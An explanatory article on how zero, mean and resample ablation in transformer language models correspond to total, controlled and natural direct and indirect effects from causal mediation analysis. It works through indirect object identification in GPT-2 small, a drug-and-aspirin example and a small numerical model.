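# Which causal effect zero, mean and resample ablation measure in neural networks

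## Ablation and the effects defined by mediation analysis

Ablation is a way to measure what one part of a neural network contributes to the network's output. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces one component's output with another value, lets the rest of the computation continue, and records the final score. The ablation drop is the intact network's score minus the score after the replacement. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts, use these drops to decide which parts matter.

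The replacement value can be zero, an average over many inputs, the value the component takes on a matched input, or a value drawn from some other input. In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) warn that this choice strongly affects which components look influential. This is because the drops measured with different replacement values have different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity a researcher wants to know, as distinct from the procedure that estimates it. Causal mediation analysis studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Statisticians in that field have defined a family of estimands for this kind of experiment, and their definitions apply to networks almost unchanged.

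### The forward pass of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Much of the work on ablation uses GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. Its input is text split into a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The forward pass, the computation from input to output, starts by giving each position in the sequence a vector, which is the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. This is the initial state of the residual stream, which is a running sum. Every later component takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output to it.

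GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes every position separately. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the work of the heads in layer i as

x_i → x_i + Σ_j h_{i,j}(x_i),

where x_i is the stream as it arrives and h_{i,j} is the output of head j. The MLP then adds a vector of its own, and the next layer starts from the new sum.

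Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. A head's query and key matrices determine how much weight it puts on each earlier position, and its value and output matrices determine what it adds to the stream from the positions with high weight. After the last layer, the network rescales the final vector (layer normalization) and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to produce one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

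A head affects the rest of the network only through the vector it adds to the residual stream, so a researcher who overwrites that vector controls everything the head does. The head's contribution to the answer still depends on what the other components have added, because later heads and MLPs transform the sum nonlinearly and the final layer normalization rescales it. Wang and colleagues note that, because of this rescaling, even a plain projection of a head's output onto a token's logit is wrongly scaled.

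### Clean and corrupted prompts

The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the next word should be "John". A model can solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, including "name mover" heads, which at the last position put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name and copy it to the output. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because its single-token answer makes success easy to score and its template varies along controlled dimensions.

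The most common score for the task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Because of the softmax, it equals the log of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, so a value of zero means they are equally likely. Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. On a prompt with exactly that value, the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the other. The correct name was the more probable of the two on 99.3% of prompts, though its own probability averaged only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same network. The difference is probably due to the scoring, since the correct name can be more probable than the other name while a third token is more probable than both.

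An effect is a contrast, here between the scores on two prompts, so it is always relative to the choice of the second prompt. The clean input x elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted input x' lacks the feature under study but otherwise resembles x as closely as possible. For the sentence above, one could form x' by changing the second "Mary" to "John". The correct answer is then "Mary", and the score, still computed as John minus Mary, should turn negative. Wang and colleagues instead put three unrelated names into the template, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave the apple to". The prompt stays grammatical, but no name repeats, so there is no single plausible answer and the score for John against Mary should be near zero. If the network treats the two names symmetrically, the first contrast yields an effect about twice as large as the second for the same x, with no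 component altered.

### The network as a causal model

Mueller and colleagues treat a network's computation graph as the full causal graph from its inputs to its outputs. A node can be any unit, from a single neuron to an entire layer, and the arrows run from earlier computation to later. This graph is the program that the network runs, whereas a causal graph in medicine or economics is a hypothesis about the world.

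A researcher studying one component M can collapse this graph to three nodes, which are the input, M and the output. M may be the output of an attention head at one position or at all positions. The input affects the output through M and along all the paths that bypass M. M(x) is the value of the component on input x, Y(x) is the score of the intact run, and Y(x, m) is the score when the network runs on x with the component set to m.

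Computing Y(x, m) leaves everything upstream of M unchanged and recomputes everything downstream with M set to m. Y(x, m) therefore includes any downstream response to the change. For example, Wang and colleagues found "backup" name movers, heads that copy the correct name to the output only when the ordinary name movers are ablated.

An ordinary forward pass is deterministic, so the same x and m always give the same score. Overwriting a component with the value it already has on x leaves the run unchanged, so Y(x, M(x)) = Y(x). Statisticians call this identity composition and have to assume it, but in a network it holds by construction.

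### Total, controlled and natural effects

The definitions are easier to understand with a patient in place of a prompt. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first published in 2001) describes a drug that has headache as a side effect. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The drug is the cause, recovery is the outcome and aspirin is the mediator. One of Pearl's patients takes aspirin if and only if given the drug, and the drug helps this patient only when taken with aspirin. We also assume that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, and we score recovery as 1 and continued illness as 0.

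| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated (x') | 0 | 0 |
| Treated (x) | 0 | 1 |

The total effect (TE) is the whole difference that the cause makes, with the mediator free to respond:

TE = Y(x) − Y(x').

The treated patient takes aspirin and recovers. Untreated, the same patient takes none and stays ill. TE is 1.

The controlled direct effect (CDE) is the difference the drug makes when a doctor fixes the aspirin dose at some level m in both conditions:

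CDE(m) = Y(x, m) − Y(x', m).

There is one such effect for every level of m. For this patient it is 1 with aspirin prescribed and 0 with aspirin forbidden. Subtracting it from the total effect leaves the portion eliminated,

PE(m) = TE − CDE(m),

the part of the drug's effect that disappears under the fixed dose. One might take that part for the effect that runs through aspirin, but Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, grants it a use in policy and denies it any interpretation as mediation. A second patient shows why. This one takes aspirin every day, treated or not, and otherwise responds like the first. Forbidding aspirin wipes out the drug's benefit, so PE is 1. Yet none of the benefit came about through a change in aspirin use, because the drug changed nothing about it.

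Now suppose that the manufacturer wants to reformulate the drug so that it no longer causes headaches. Would it still work? No fixed dose answers the question, since each patient would go on taking whatever aspirin he or she takes without the drug. The relevant quantity is the natural direct effect (NDE), in which the mediator keeps its untreated value, person by person:

NDE = Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x').

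The first patient's untreated aspirin level is zero and the drug does nothing without aspirin, so the NDE is 0 and the reformulated drug would be useless to this patient. Pearl calls natural effects "descriptive" because they preserve the actual relation between cause and mediator, and calls controlled effects "prescriptive".

Indirect effects have no controlled version. Holding M fixed blocks the path through M, but holding M fixed at any value cannot block the paths around it. What an investigator can do is hold the input constant and switch the mediator between the two values it would naturally take. There are two ways to do so. The total indirect effect (TIE) makes the switch in the treated condition,

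TIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x')),

and the pure indirect effect (PIE) makes it in the untreated one,

PIE = Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x').

Take away the treated patient's aspirin and recovery fails, so TIE is 1. Give the untreated patient the aspirin that treatment would have prompted and nothing happens, so PIE is 0. All of the drug's effect passes through aspirin on one measure, and none of it on the other. There is no contradiction here. Drug and aspirin work only in combination, and the two measures differ in whether they credit the mediator with the combination. In general

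TIE − PIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x', M(x)) + Y(x'),

which is the interaction between input and mediator.

Each indirect effect has a corresponding direct effect, and the two add up to the total effect. TE = NDE + TIE always holds, and so does TE = PIE + [Y(x) − Y(x', M(x))], where the term in brackets is the total direct effect. In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020) see the existence of two decompositions as exposing an arbitrary assumption in the original question, not as a defect. The assumption is that a total effect consists of two parts that do not interact. This is true in a linear system, where Pearl shows that direct effects reduce to path coefficients, which are the same at every value of the mediator, and that the total effect is the ordinary sum of the direct and indirect effects.

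All these quantities can also be averaged over units, which are patients in medicine and prompt pairs in a network. A prompt pair as a unit means everything that x and x' have in common. The average can hide large differences between units. In a toy example by Nguyen and colleagues, a preparation course raises the college readiness of eight students by 1.625 points on average, but two of them score a point lower than they would have without it.

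Most of the technical literature on mediation deals with a problem that does not arise in neural networks. Y(x, M(x')) is the outcome for a patient who takes the drug but also takes the dose of aspirin they would have taken without it. No one can observe that dose in a patient who is on the drug. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomized crossover trial, in which every patient goes through both conditions, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Pearl relied on the assumption that outcomes under one condition are independent of mediator values under the other, which no randomized experiment could test.

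In a network, a researcher can compute the same quantity with two runs, first running x' and saving the component's value, then running x with the saved value written in. Nguyen and colleagues divide mediation analysis into defining an effect, establishing that data can identify it, and estimating it. A researcher who can set a network's internal values and rerun it can skip the second step and estimate the effect by averaging over enough prompts. Defining the effect takes as much work as before, and a careless definition is easier to overlook when every candidate can be computed so quickly.

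### The two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

The controlled direct effect is the oldest of these ideas in its modern form. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace it to a 1986 paper by Robins. In 1992, Robins and Greenland added the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect, where "pure" marks the first step in a decomposition and "total" the second. Pearl renamed the pure direct effect the natural direct effect in 2001. Earlier work on mediation had not needed separate names for controlled and pure direct effects because it used linear models, in which, as Richardson and Rotnitzky point out, the two are the same.

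The renaming caused no problems for direct effects, but it left "natural indirect effect" with two meanings. Pearl defined it as Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x'), which is PIE. Many later authors wanted an indirect effect that would add to the natural direct effect to give TE, so they used the same name for Y(x) − Y(x, M(x')), which is TIE. Miles follows this second usage and describes it as common in the mediation literature. Swapping x and x' in Pearl's definition and reversing the sign gives TIE. But the first patient above has a natural indirect effect of 0 in Pearl's sense and 1 in Miles's, so readers can't tell which effect a paper measured unless it gives the formula or uses the name TIE or PIE.

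### Effects with a random draw

The last family of effects replaces the mediator's own value with a random one. VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins defined these "randomized interventional analogs" of the natural effects in 2014, for studies in which the natural effects cannot be identified. Miles traces the basic idea to a 2003 paper by Robins and finds nearly identical effects in several papers published between 2003 and 2014.

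Let G(x) be a random draw from the distribution of the mediator under the clean condition, and G(x') a draw from its distribution under the corrupted condition. The draw may take account of background characteristics, such as a patient's age or, in a language model, the template of the sentence. Beyond that it has no connection to the individual who receives it. The two effects are

NDE^R = E[Y(x, G(x'))] − E[Y(x', G(x'))],

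NIE^R = E[Y(x, G(x))] − E[Y(x, G(x'))],

where E stands for the average over individuals and draws. They look like NDE and TIE with G written in place of M. The difference is that G(x) need not be the value that belongs to this x, so E[Y(x, G(x))] need not equal E[Y(x)]. The two effects add up to a total effect of their own,

TE^R = E[Y(x, G(x))] − E[Y(x', G(x'))],

and in general that is not TE.

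The aspirin example shows how much the two total effects can differ. Suppose half the population is like Pearl's patient, who takes aspirin when treated and recovers. The other half never take aspirin, and the drug does nothing for them, with or without aspirin. If everyone is treated, half recover, so TE is 0.5. If everyone is treated but aspirin is assigned at random, at the same one-in-two rate at which treated people take it, only half of those who could benefit from the combination get aspirin. A quarter of the population then recovers, so TE^R is 0.25. The effect is smaller because random assignment removes the match between who takes aspirin and who benefits from it.

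### A small numerical model

For networks, an invented model with one component and two prompt pairs has enough structure to keep these quantities apart. Its score is

Y = B(1 + M²),

where M is the output of one head, here a single number and not a vector, and B is the contribution of the rest of the network. The input determines both. B does not respond to M, so the model leaves out backup heads and other such reactions.

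| Prompt pair | Input | B | M | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | Corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Clean | 4 | 3 | 40 |
| 2 | Corrupted | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The total effect is 9 for the first pair and 35 for the second. The mean score is 25 on clean prompts and 3 on corrupted ones, so the total effect averages 22. The units are arbitrary, and real logit differences are much smaller.

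In this example, B multiplies the head's term, so the head and the rest of the network interact, as the drug and aspirin do. M is squared, so the score at an average value of M differs from the average of the scores. Among the clean prompts, the larger B occurs with the larger M, and random draws would disturb this pairing. The corrupted prompt silences the head in the first pair but not in the second. There, M is still 2, the same value it has on the first pair's clean prompt. Because the score is a product, no fixed share of the 22 points belongs to the head, and the number an ablation assigns to it depends on the value that replaces M.

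## Working out which effect a reported score measures

An ablation score is a difference between runs of the network. Papers seldom write this difference in the notation of mediation analysis, but a reader can usually reconstruct it. Every effect defined above compares the output under two conditions, each consisting of an input and a value for the component. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible conditions into five types and defines each direct or indirect effect using two of them.

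### Listing the runs

A reader can identify the estimand by listing the runs that enter the score, along with the input the network received and the value the component had in each. An intact run counts as a run with the component at its own value. The reader can then write out the subtraction and look for it among the definitions.

| Subtraction | Inputs | Component values | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
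| Y(x) − Y(x') | x and x' | M(x) and M(x') | TE |
| Y(x, m) − Y(x', m) | x and x' | m in both | CDE(m) |
| Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x') | x and x' | M(x') in both | NDE |
| Y(x) − Y(x, M(x')) | x in both | M(x) and M(x') | TIE |
| Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x') | x' in both | M(x) and M(x') | PIE |
| Y(x) − Y(x, m) | x in both | M(x) and m | Ablation drop |

The name of the method is not enough to tell which effect a score measures. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction* that some papers use "activation patching" only for replacing an activation with its value from a run on another input, while others also use it for zero and mean ablation.

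Checking what value a component was given requires reading the code as well as the paper. In GPT-2 small, an output projection matrix combines the results of all the heads in a layer before the layer adds them to the residual stream. To zero one head, the code must insert the zeros before this matrix, but a programmer can easily insert them after it, where every channel already mixes all 12 heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two versions on a copying task. Their scores are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and none of the five heads that rank highest under one version is in the top five under the other. A paper with this bug reports the effect of zeroing channels of the combined output, not the effect of setting a head to zero.

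### The ablation drop and the controlled direct effect

Zero ablation on a clean prompt computes Y(x, 0), one of the two terms in the controlled direct effect CDE(0). The published score measures CDE(0) only if the researcher also ablated the component on the corrupted prompt and subtracted one ablated score from the other. The usual calculation instead compares an ablated run with an unablated run on the same input. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, researchers compare the output under the intervention with the baseline output and report the drop in performance.

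A direct effect is an effect of changing the input. *Mediation Analysis With Intermediate Confounding* explains that controlled and natural direct effects are both called direct because each compares two worlds that differ in the exposure but in which the mediator's value for any one individual is the same. An ablation drop is instead the effect of changing the component while keeping the input fixed.

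The drop is also not an indirect effect in general, because zero or an average need not equal either of the values that the component takes under the two inputs. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) make this point about the mean ablations of Wang and colleagues, which write in a value that no input produces and so do not define a pure indirect effect. Nguyen and colleagues include such comparisons in a broad class of "interventional effects". These effects compare a condition in which someone manipulates the exposure or the mediator with a condition that has a different manipulation or none, and many of them are neither direct nor indirect. The ablation drop is a valid causal effect of this kind, namely the effect of overwriting the component on a given prompt.

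The running model shows how far apart the quantities can be. With the head at zero, the score B(1 + M²) reduces to B, which is 2 and 4 on the clean prompts and 1 on both corrupted prompts. These are the averages over the two pairs:

| | Intact | Head at zero | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompts | 25 | 3 | 22 |
| Corrupted prompts | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean minus corrupted | 22 | 2 | 20 |

A typical ablation study would report 22, the value at the end of the first row. The controlled direct effect is 2, the value in the middle of the last row, so calling 22 the controlled direct effect would overstate it by a factor of eleven.

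Two of the matches in this table are coincidences. The clean drop and the total effect both average 22, but the drops in the two pairs are 8 and 36, while the total effects are 9 and 35. Likewise, the corrupted drop and the controlled direct effect both average 2, but the drops are 0 and 4, while the effects are 1 and 3. A score can therefore match an effect numerically without measuring it.

### The portion eliminated as a difference between two drops

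The 20 in the corner of the table is the portion eliminated. Regrouping the four terms in its definition turns it into a difference between two ablation drops:

PE(m) = TE − CDE(m)

= [Y(x) − Y(x')] − [Y(x, m) − Y(x', m)]

= [Y(x) − Y(x, m)] − [Y(x') − Y(x', m)].

Subtracting along the bottom row of the table (22 − 2) or down the last column (22 − 2) gives the same result, 20. Ablating a head may damage the network's output on any prompt, including prompts without the feature under study. The drop on the corrupted prompt measures that general damage, so subtracting it, as in the last column, leaves the part of the drop that depends on the feature. This requires an extra ablated run for each corrupted prompt, plus an intact run if the researcher does not already have one.

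In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) ran all four cells. They gave Pythia-410M, an open language model, prompts with 200 evidence symbols, either 150 B's and 50 C's or the reverse, and measured how the logit difference between two answer words changed with the counts, which is a total effect. They then zeroed a selected set of heads at the final position under both counts and measured the change again, which gives CDE(0) with the whole set as the component. Their "ablation gain" is the difference between the two changes, which is the portion eliminated.

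Li and colleagues mostly report a ratio they call shrink, 1 − |CDE(0)|/|TE|. If the ablated effect keeps its sign, shrink equals what Miles calls the proportion eliminated, PE/TE. When all the C's came first, the total effect was 1.965 and ablating 12 heads gave a shrink of 0.655. The controlled direct effect was therefore about 0.68 in size and, if the sign held, the portion eliminated was about 1.29. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer gave a shrink of only 0.04.

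The ratio uses absolute values, so a small remaining effect gives the same result as an equally small reversed one. When all the B's came first, the total effect was 0.239 and ablating a single head gave a shrink of 0.906. The remaining effect could be +0.022, in which case ablation removed 0.217, or −0.022, in which case it removed 0.261, more than the total effect.

Averaging TE, CDE(m) and PE(m) requires only a set of clean prompts and a set of corrupted ones, because the average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Li and colleagues therefore did not need to pair the prompts. Natural effects do require pairs, because each M(x') has to go into the run on the x paired with x'.

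The portion eliminated need not pass through the component, as the patient who took aspirin every day showed. The same thing happens in the example model if the head's output in the second pair is 2 on both prompts. The scores are then 20 and 5, and zero ablation lowers them by 16 and 4, so the portion eliminated is 12. It is 12 even though the head's output is the same on both prompts, because the head amplifies a difference that reaches the output by another route.

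A natural indirect effect also doesn't establish what would happen if the intermediate variable were blocked, which requires a controlled effect. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates*, an epidemiology paper, warns that if a natural indirect effect is 50% of the total effect, one cannot infer that blocking the intermediate variable would prevent 50% of the outcomes due to the exposure.

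### When one drop is enough

The clean drop equals the portion eliminated whenever the drop on the corrupted input is zero. This happens if the component already has the value m on that input, as in the first pair of the running model, where M(x') is 0 and both quantities are 8. It also happens if the rest of the network does not use the component on x'. Neither condition holds in the second pair, where the clean drop is 36 and the portion eliminated is 32. The averages of the two quantities are equal if the corrupted drops average zero, but individual corrupted drops can still be large if they have opposite signs and cancel.

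In indirect object identification, the choice of corrupted prompt can guarantee that the average clean drop equals the portion eliminated. This holds for a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names if the researcher drew the two names in the score at random. Neither name then has an advantage on average, whether the head is intact or set to a constant, so the corrupted drops average zero.

Changing the second "Mary" to "John" in the corrupted prompt gives another ordinary prompt for the same task, with the opposite answer. The score is still John's logit minus Mary's, so if both orders of the names are equally common, a constant ablation raises the average corrupted score by as much as it lowers the average clean score. The portion eliminated is then twice the clean drop. The total effect is also twice the intact clean score, so the proportion eliminated is the same under both designs.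 Drops reported as a percentage of the intact score are therefore safer to use here than drops reported in logits.

### A score that changes the component on both prompts

An ablation run on both prompts measures the portion eliminated only if the component has the same value in both. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each that support the verdict. Their prompts come in pairs, a true statement x and a false version x', and the score Y is higher the more the model favours the answer "true". In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference Y(x) − Y(x') averaged 7.78 without ablation. When they swapped the core neuron's values between the two prompts, the difference fell to 3.67. They report the fall, 52.7% of the original, as the share for which the neuron is responsible.

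The list of runs has four entries, and the subtraction is

[Y(x) − Y(x')] − [Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x', M(x))]

= [Y(x) − Y(x, M(x'))] + [Y(x', M(x)) − Y(x')]

= TIE + PIE.

The score is the sum of the two indirect effects. If a neuron transmitted the entire effect, exchanging its values would reverse the difference, each indirect effect would equal the total effect, and the "share" would be 200%. On a scale where complete mediation is 100%, the Llama neuron's average indirect effect is about 26% of the total. The shares for the other three models, 53.9% to 56.6%, are also halved. Halving the shares doesn't change which neurons rank highest, but it affects the claim that one or two neurons carry more than half of the effect.

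Ahmad and colleagues also define an intervention that sets the neuron to the midpoint of its two values on both prompts. If they had used it here, the neuron would have had the same value in both runs, so the fall would have been the portion eliminated at the midpoint.

### The second meaning of "direct effect"

So far the input has been the cause and the component the mediator. Many interpretability papers instead make the component the cause and the later layers the mediators. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, which reports ablation experiments on a language model at Google DeepMind, define their effects this way. The prompt is a fixed context, and the change is from the component's own value to the ablated one. If R(x) stands for the values of all the other components in the intact run, their definitions are

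total effect = Y(x, m) − Y(x),

direct effect = Y(x, m, R(x)) − Y(x).

McGrath and colleagues define the total effect as the ablation drop with the sign reversed. They measure the direct effect in a run where the component has its ablated value and every other component keeps its value from the intact run, so later layers cannot adjust to the ablation. Only components at the last token position can have a direct effect, because information from earlier positions has to pass through a later attention layer to reach the output. For zero ablation, they show that multiplying the component's output by the unembedding matrix, with the scale of the final normalization held fixed, gives this direct effect apart from its sign. Papers can therefore report a head's direct effect on the logits without ablating anything.

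In the running model no other component responds to the head, so its direct effect in this second sense is the full −22. The controlled direct effect of the input, with the head at zero, is 2. Depending on the terminology, either number can be called the "direct effect" of a zero ablation, even though they have opposite signs.

To measure the indirect effect, McGrath and colleagues restore the component to its original value and give the later layers what they call their ablation values. In their formula, however, these are the values the later layers take on the alternative prompt, where every earlier component may differ too. To isolate the component's influence through the later layers, one would take those layers' values from the run in which only the component changed.

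Other papers use the same scheme in different words. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) defines the total effect of one node on another by an intervention on the node, and the direct effect by an intervention on the single edge between them, so that other nodes still receive the original value. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) uses the scheme to test whether four later heads transmit the effect of Head 3. The researchers zeroed Head 3 twice, once with the rest of the network free to respond and once with the four heads frozen at their intact values. Their "mediated fraction" is the proportion of the ablation effect that freezing removes. It was 0.030 for these heads and −0.041 for four control heads, so the four later heads transmit very little of Head 3's effect. The fraction does not measure how much of the *input's* effect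 passes through Head 3, because the input is the same in both runs.

A "direct effect" can have either of two meanings, depending on what differs between the two runs used to measure it. If the inputs differ, the input is the cause. If the inputs are the same and the component differs, the component is the cause, and the mediators are whatever the researcher froze.

### Ablation and mediation as different causal graphs

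Geiger and colleagues draw the same distinction with graphs. Their theory describes an interpretability method by a small causal model that summarizes the network. For a component that completely mediates the effect of the input, the summary is a chain:

input → component → output.

There is no arrow straight from input to output, and the indirect effect equals the total effect. For ablation, the summary is a collider, a graph in which two arrows meet at one variable:

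input → output ← switch.

The switch is 0 if the component keeps the value the input gives it, and 1 if a researcher has overwritten that value. No arrow leads from the input to the switch, because the researcher's decision to ablate doesn't depend on the input.

In the collider, an ablation drop is the effect of the switch at one setting of the input. It doesn't measure what the input does to the component, because the graph has no variable for the component's ordinary values. Geiger and colleagues similarly conclude that ablations meant to erase a concept test whether a model uses the concept but don't show how. In this graph, the portion eliminated is the interaction between input and switch, which is the amount by which the effect of ablating changes when the input changes. Two causes can interact without an arrow from one to the other, which is why the modified head above could have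 a portion eliminated of 12 while transmitting nothing.

The difference lies in which runs are compared, not in the operation on the network. Geiger and colleagues say that mediation analysis is compatible with ablation as well as with values from another input, and the run Y(x, 0) can be used to compute either a drop or a controlled direct effect. Their own definitions of direct and indirect effects use values from another input and measure both effects relative to a base input. As with Pearl's definition, the indirect effect is PIE when the base is corrupted and TIE with the sign reversed when the base is clean. A paper that cites a formal definition therefore still has to state which prompt was the base.

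## Replacing a component with a constant

Zero and mean ablation each replace a component's output with a constant m of the same shape on every prompt. For zero ablation, m is a vector of zeros. For mean ablation, m is the average of the component's outputs over a set of reference prompts. Running the network on x with the component set to m gives Y(x, m). In the causal-model terms of McGrath and colleagues, the intervention replaces the function that computes the component with a constant function, which removes every arrow from the input to the component.

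When a component is replaced with a constant m, whether zero or another value, the run's output Y(x, m) is one of the two terms of CDE(m).

### The effect as a function of the constant

In the running model, B averages 3 on the clean prompts and 1 on the corrupted prompts, so the average controlled direct effect is

CDE(m) = 3(1 + m²) − (1 + m²) = 2(1 + m²).

Zero ablation evaluates this function at m = 0, and mean ablation evaluates it at the mean. The clean drop is 25 − 3(1 + m²), and the portion eliminated is 22 − CDE(m).

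| Constant | m | Clean drop | CDE(m) | PE(m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| Mean of the corrupted prompts | 1 | 19 | 4 | 18 |
| Mean of all four prompts | 1.75 | 12.8 | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| Mean of the clean prompts | 2.5 | 3.25 | 14.5 | 7.5 |

The head multiplies B, so a larger constant amplifies the difference in B between the two prompts. The controlled direct effect rises from 2 to 20 as the constant goes from 0 to 3, the range of the head's values on these four prompts. The claim that the head is responsible for 91% of the total effect ((22 − 2) / 22) holds only when the head is set to zero. When the head is set to its clean mean, its share is 34%.

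Without an interaction between input and head, the controlled direct effect would be the same at every constant. If the score were B + M², for example, CDE(m) would always be 2. The clean drop would still depend on the constant, though. It would be 6.5 for zero ablation and 5.5 for ablation to the corrupted mean. So when zero and mean ablation give different drops, it does not follow that the component interacts with the input. Subtracting one drop from the other cancels the intact run:

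[Y(x) − Y(x, 0)] − [Y(x) − Y(x, 1)] = Y(x, 1) − Y(x, 0).

In the running model this is 22 − 19 = 3, the effect of moving the head from 0 to 1 on the clean prompts, where the head actually outputs 2 or 3. To test for an interaction, a researcher has to compare CDE(m) at two constants, which requires ablated runs on the corrupted prompts too.

In medicine there is usually a reason to prefer one value of m. Miles discusses a study of two HIV drug regimens in Nigeria where the mediator is the share of their pills that patients take, split into three levels at 80% and 95%. Each level has its own controlled direct effect, and the one for the top level compares the regimens under a programme that made everyone take nearly all their pills. Researchers seldom have a similar reason to fix an attention head at a particular value. Pruning is an exception, because an engineer who deletes a head to save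 computation gets the same network as one with that head set to zero, so Y(x, 0) is the score the engineer needs.

### Prompts, positions and templates behind a mean

A paper that reports mean ablation has to specify which prompts it averaged over, because the choice affects the measured drop, as the table above shows. The clean mean preserves whatever the clean prompts have in common, which can include the feature under study, so the drop is only 3.25. The corrupted mean instead preserves what prompts without that feature have in common.

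Researchers must also choose between one mean for all token positions and a separate mean for each. Suppose a head outputs 3 at the last of 12 positions and 0 at the others on every prompt, so its output carries no information about the prompt. Replacing the output with a separate mean for each position leaves the run unchanged, so the score doesn't drop. Replacing it with a single mean puts 0.25 at every position, which may change the score because the output no longer varies by position. With separate means, m is a list of 12 vectors, and the controlled direct effect is the effect of the input when the component is held at those vectors.

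Computing a mean for each position makes sense only if a position plays the same role in every prompt. In the indirect-object prompts, the repeated name is always at the same position within a given template, provided every name is a single token. Another template may have a verb at that position, in which case an average across templates mixes names with verbs. Computing a separate mean for each template avoids this. The two prompts in a pair share a template, so both ablated runs receive the same constant and their difference is still a controlled direct effect. But each template now has its own effect, which makes 15 effects for the indirect-object prompts.

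The average of these effects need not equal the effect at the overall mean. If the two pairs of the running model came from different templates, the corrupted means would be 0 and 2, and the controlled direct effects would be 1 and 15. Their average is 8, whereas the effect at the overall corrupted mean is 4. Each template here has only one corrupted prompt, so its mean is the head's value on that prompt, and 1 and 15 are also the natural direct effects of the two pairs. A controlled effect becomes a natural one as the groups used for averaging narrow to single prompts.

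The variable that defines the groups must have the same value for x and x'. If a researcher computed a separate mean for each correct answer and the two prompts had different answers, the component would be set to different values in the two runs, and the difference in output would no longer be a controlled direct effect.

### Shifted zeros and re-coded components

The zero point of a component is a convention. Let N = M − 1 and rewrite the score as

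Y = B(1 + (N + 1)²).

The rewritten network gives the same score as the original on every prompt. But setting N to zero sets M to 1, so zero ablation now yields a controlled direct effect of 4 instead of 2, and a clean drop of 19 instead of 22.

The same thing can happen in GPT-2. Each head adds a fixed bias vector to its values, and because the head's attention weights sum to one, this bias contributes the same vector to the head's output on every input. Moving that vector into the bias the layer adds to the residual stream doesn't change the network's output, but zeroing the head then no longer removes the vector. Zero is better justified for a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative and therefore often does so in ordinary runs.

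A shift doesn't affect mean ablation. On the corrupted prompts N is −1 and 1, so its average is 0, which again corresponds to M = 1. Rescaling the component or changing its basis linearly doesn't matter either, because averaging before or after the transformation gives the same result.

A nonlinear re-coding, such as P = M², is different. P contains the same information as M because the head's output is never negative in the running model, and the score becomes B(1 + P). On the corrupted prompts, P takes the values 0 and 4, which average 2. This average corresponds to M = √2, where the controlled direct effect is 6.

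| Coding of the head | CDE under zero ablation | CDE under ablation to the corrupted mean |
|---|---|---|
| M | 2 | 4 |
| N = M − 1 | 4 | 4 |
| P = M² | 2 | 6 |

Researchers can mean-ablate an attention pattern by averaging either the attention weights or the scores from which the network computes them, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, giving the first 50% on one prompt and 98% on another. The average weight is 74%. The network computes these weights by applying a softmax to the scores, and the first position's score exceeds the second's by 0 on the first prompt and by 4 on the other. Averaging the scores gives a difference of 2, which the softmax turns into a weight of 88%.

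Replacing a component's value with one copied from another run has the same effect however the component encodes its values. For any invertible re-coding g, writing g(M(x')) into the re-coded component puts the network in the same state as writing M(x') into the original, whether x' is the paired prompt or a random one.

### Constants that no input produces

Ablation to the corrupted mean sets the head's output to 1 in the running example, although the head outputs 0, 2 or 3 on every actual prompt. In a real network, training adapts the later layers to the values that components normally produce. An unfamiliar value may disrupt those layers, and the drop would then reflect the disruption more than the component's role in the intact network.

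CDE(m) is still well defined for such a constant, and the code computes it exactly, but it is unclear whether the effect matters. Medical data usually rule out such cases. Miles lists positivity among the conditions for estimating these effects, which means that the relevant levels of the mediator must occur. For example, nobody can estimate the effect of a dose that no patient takes. Ablation has no such restriction, because a network returns a score for any constant.

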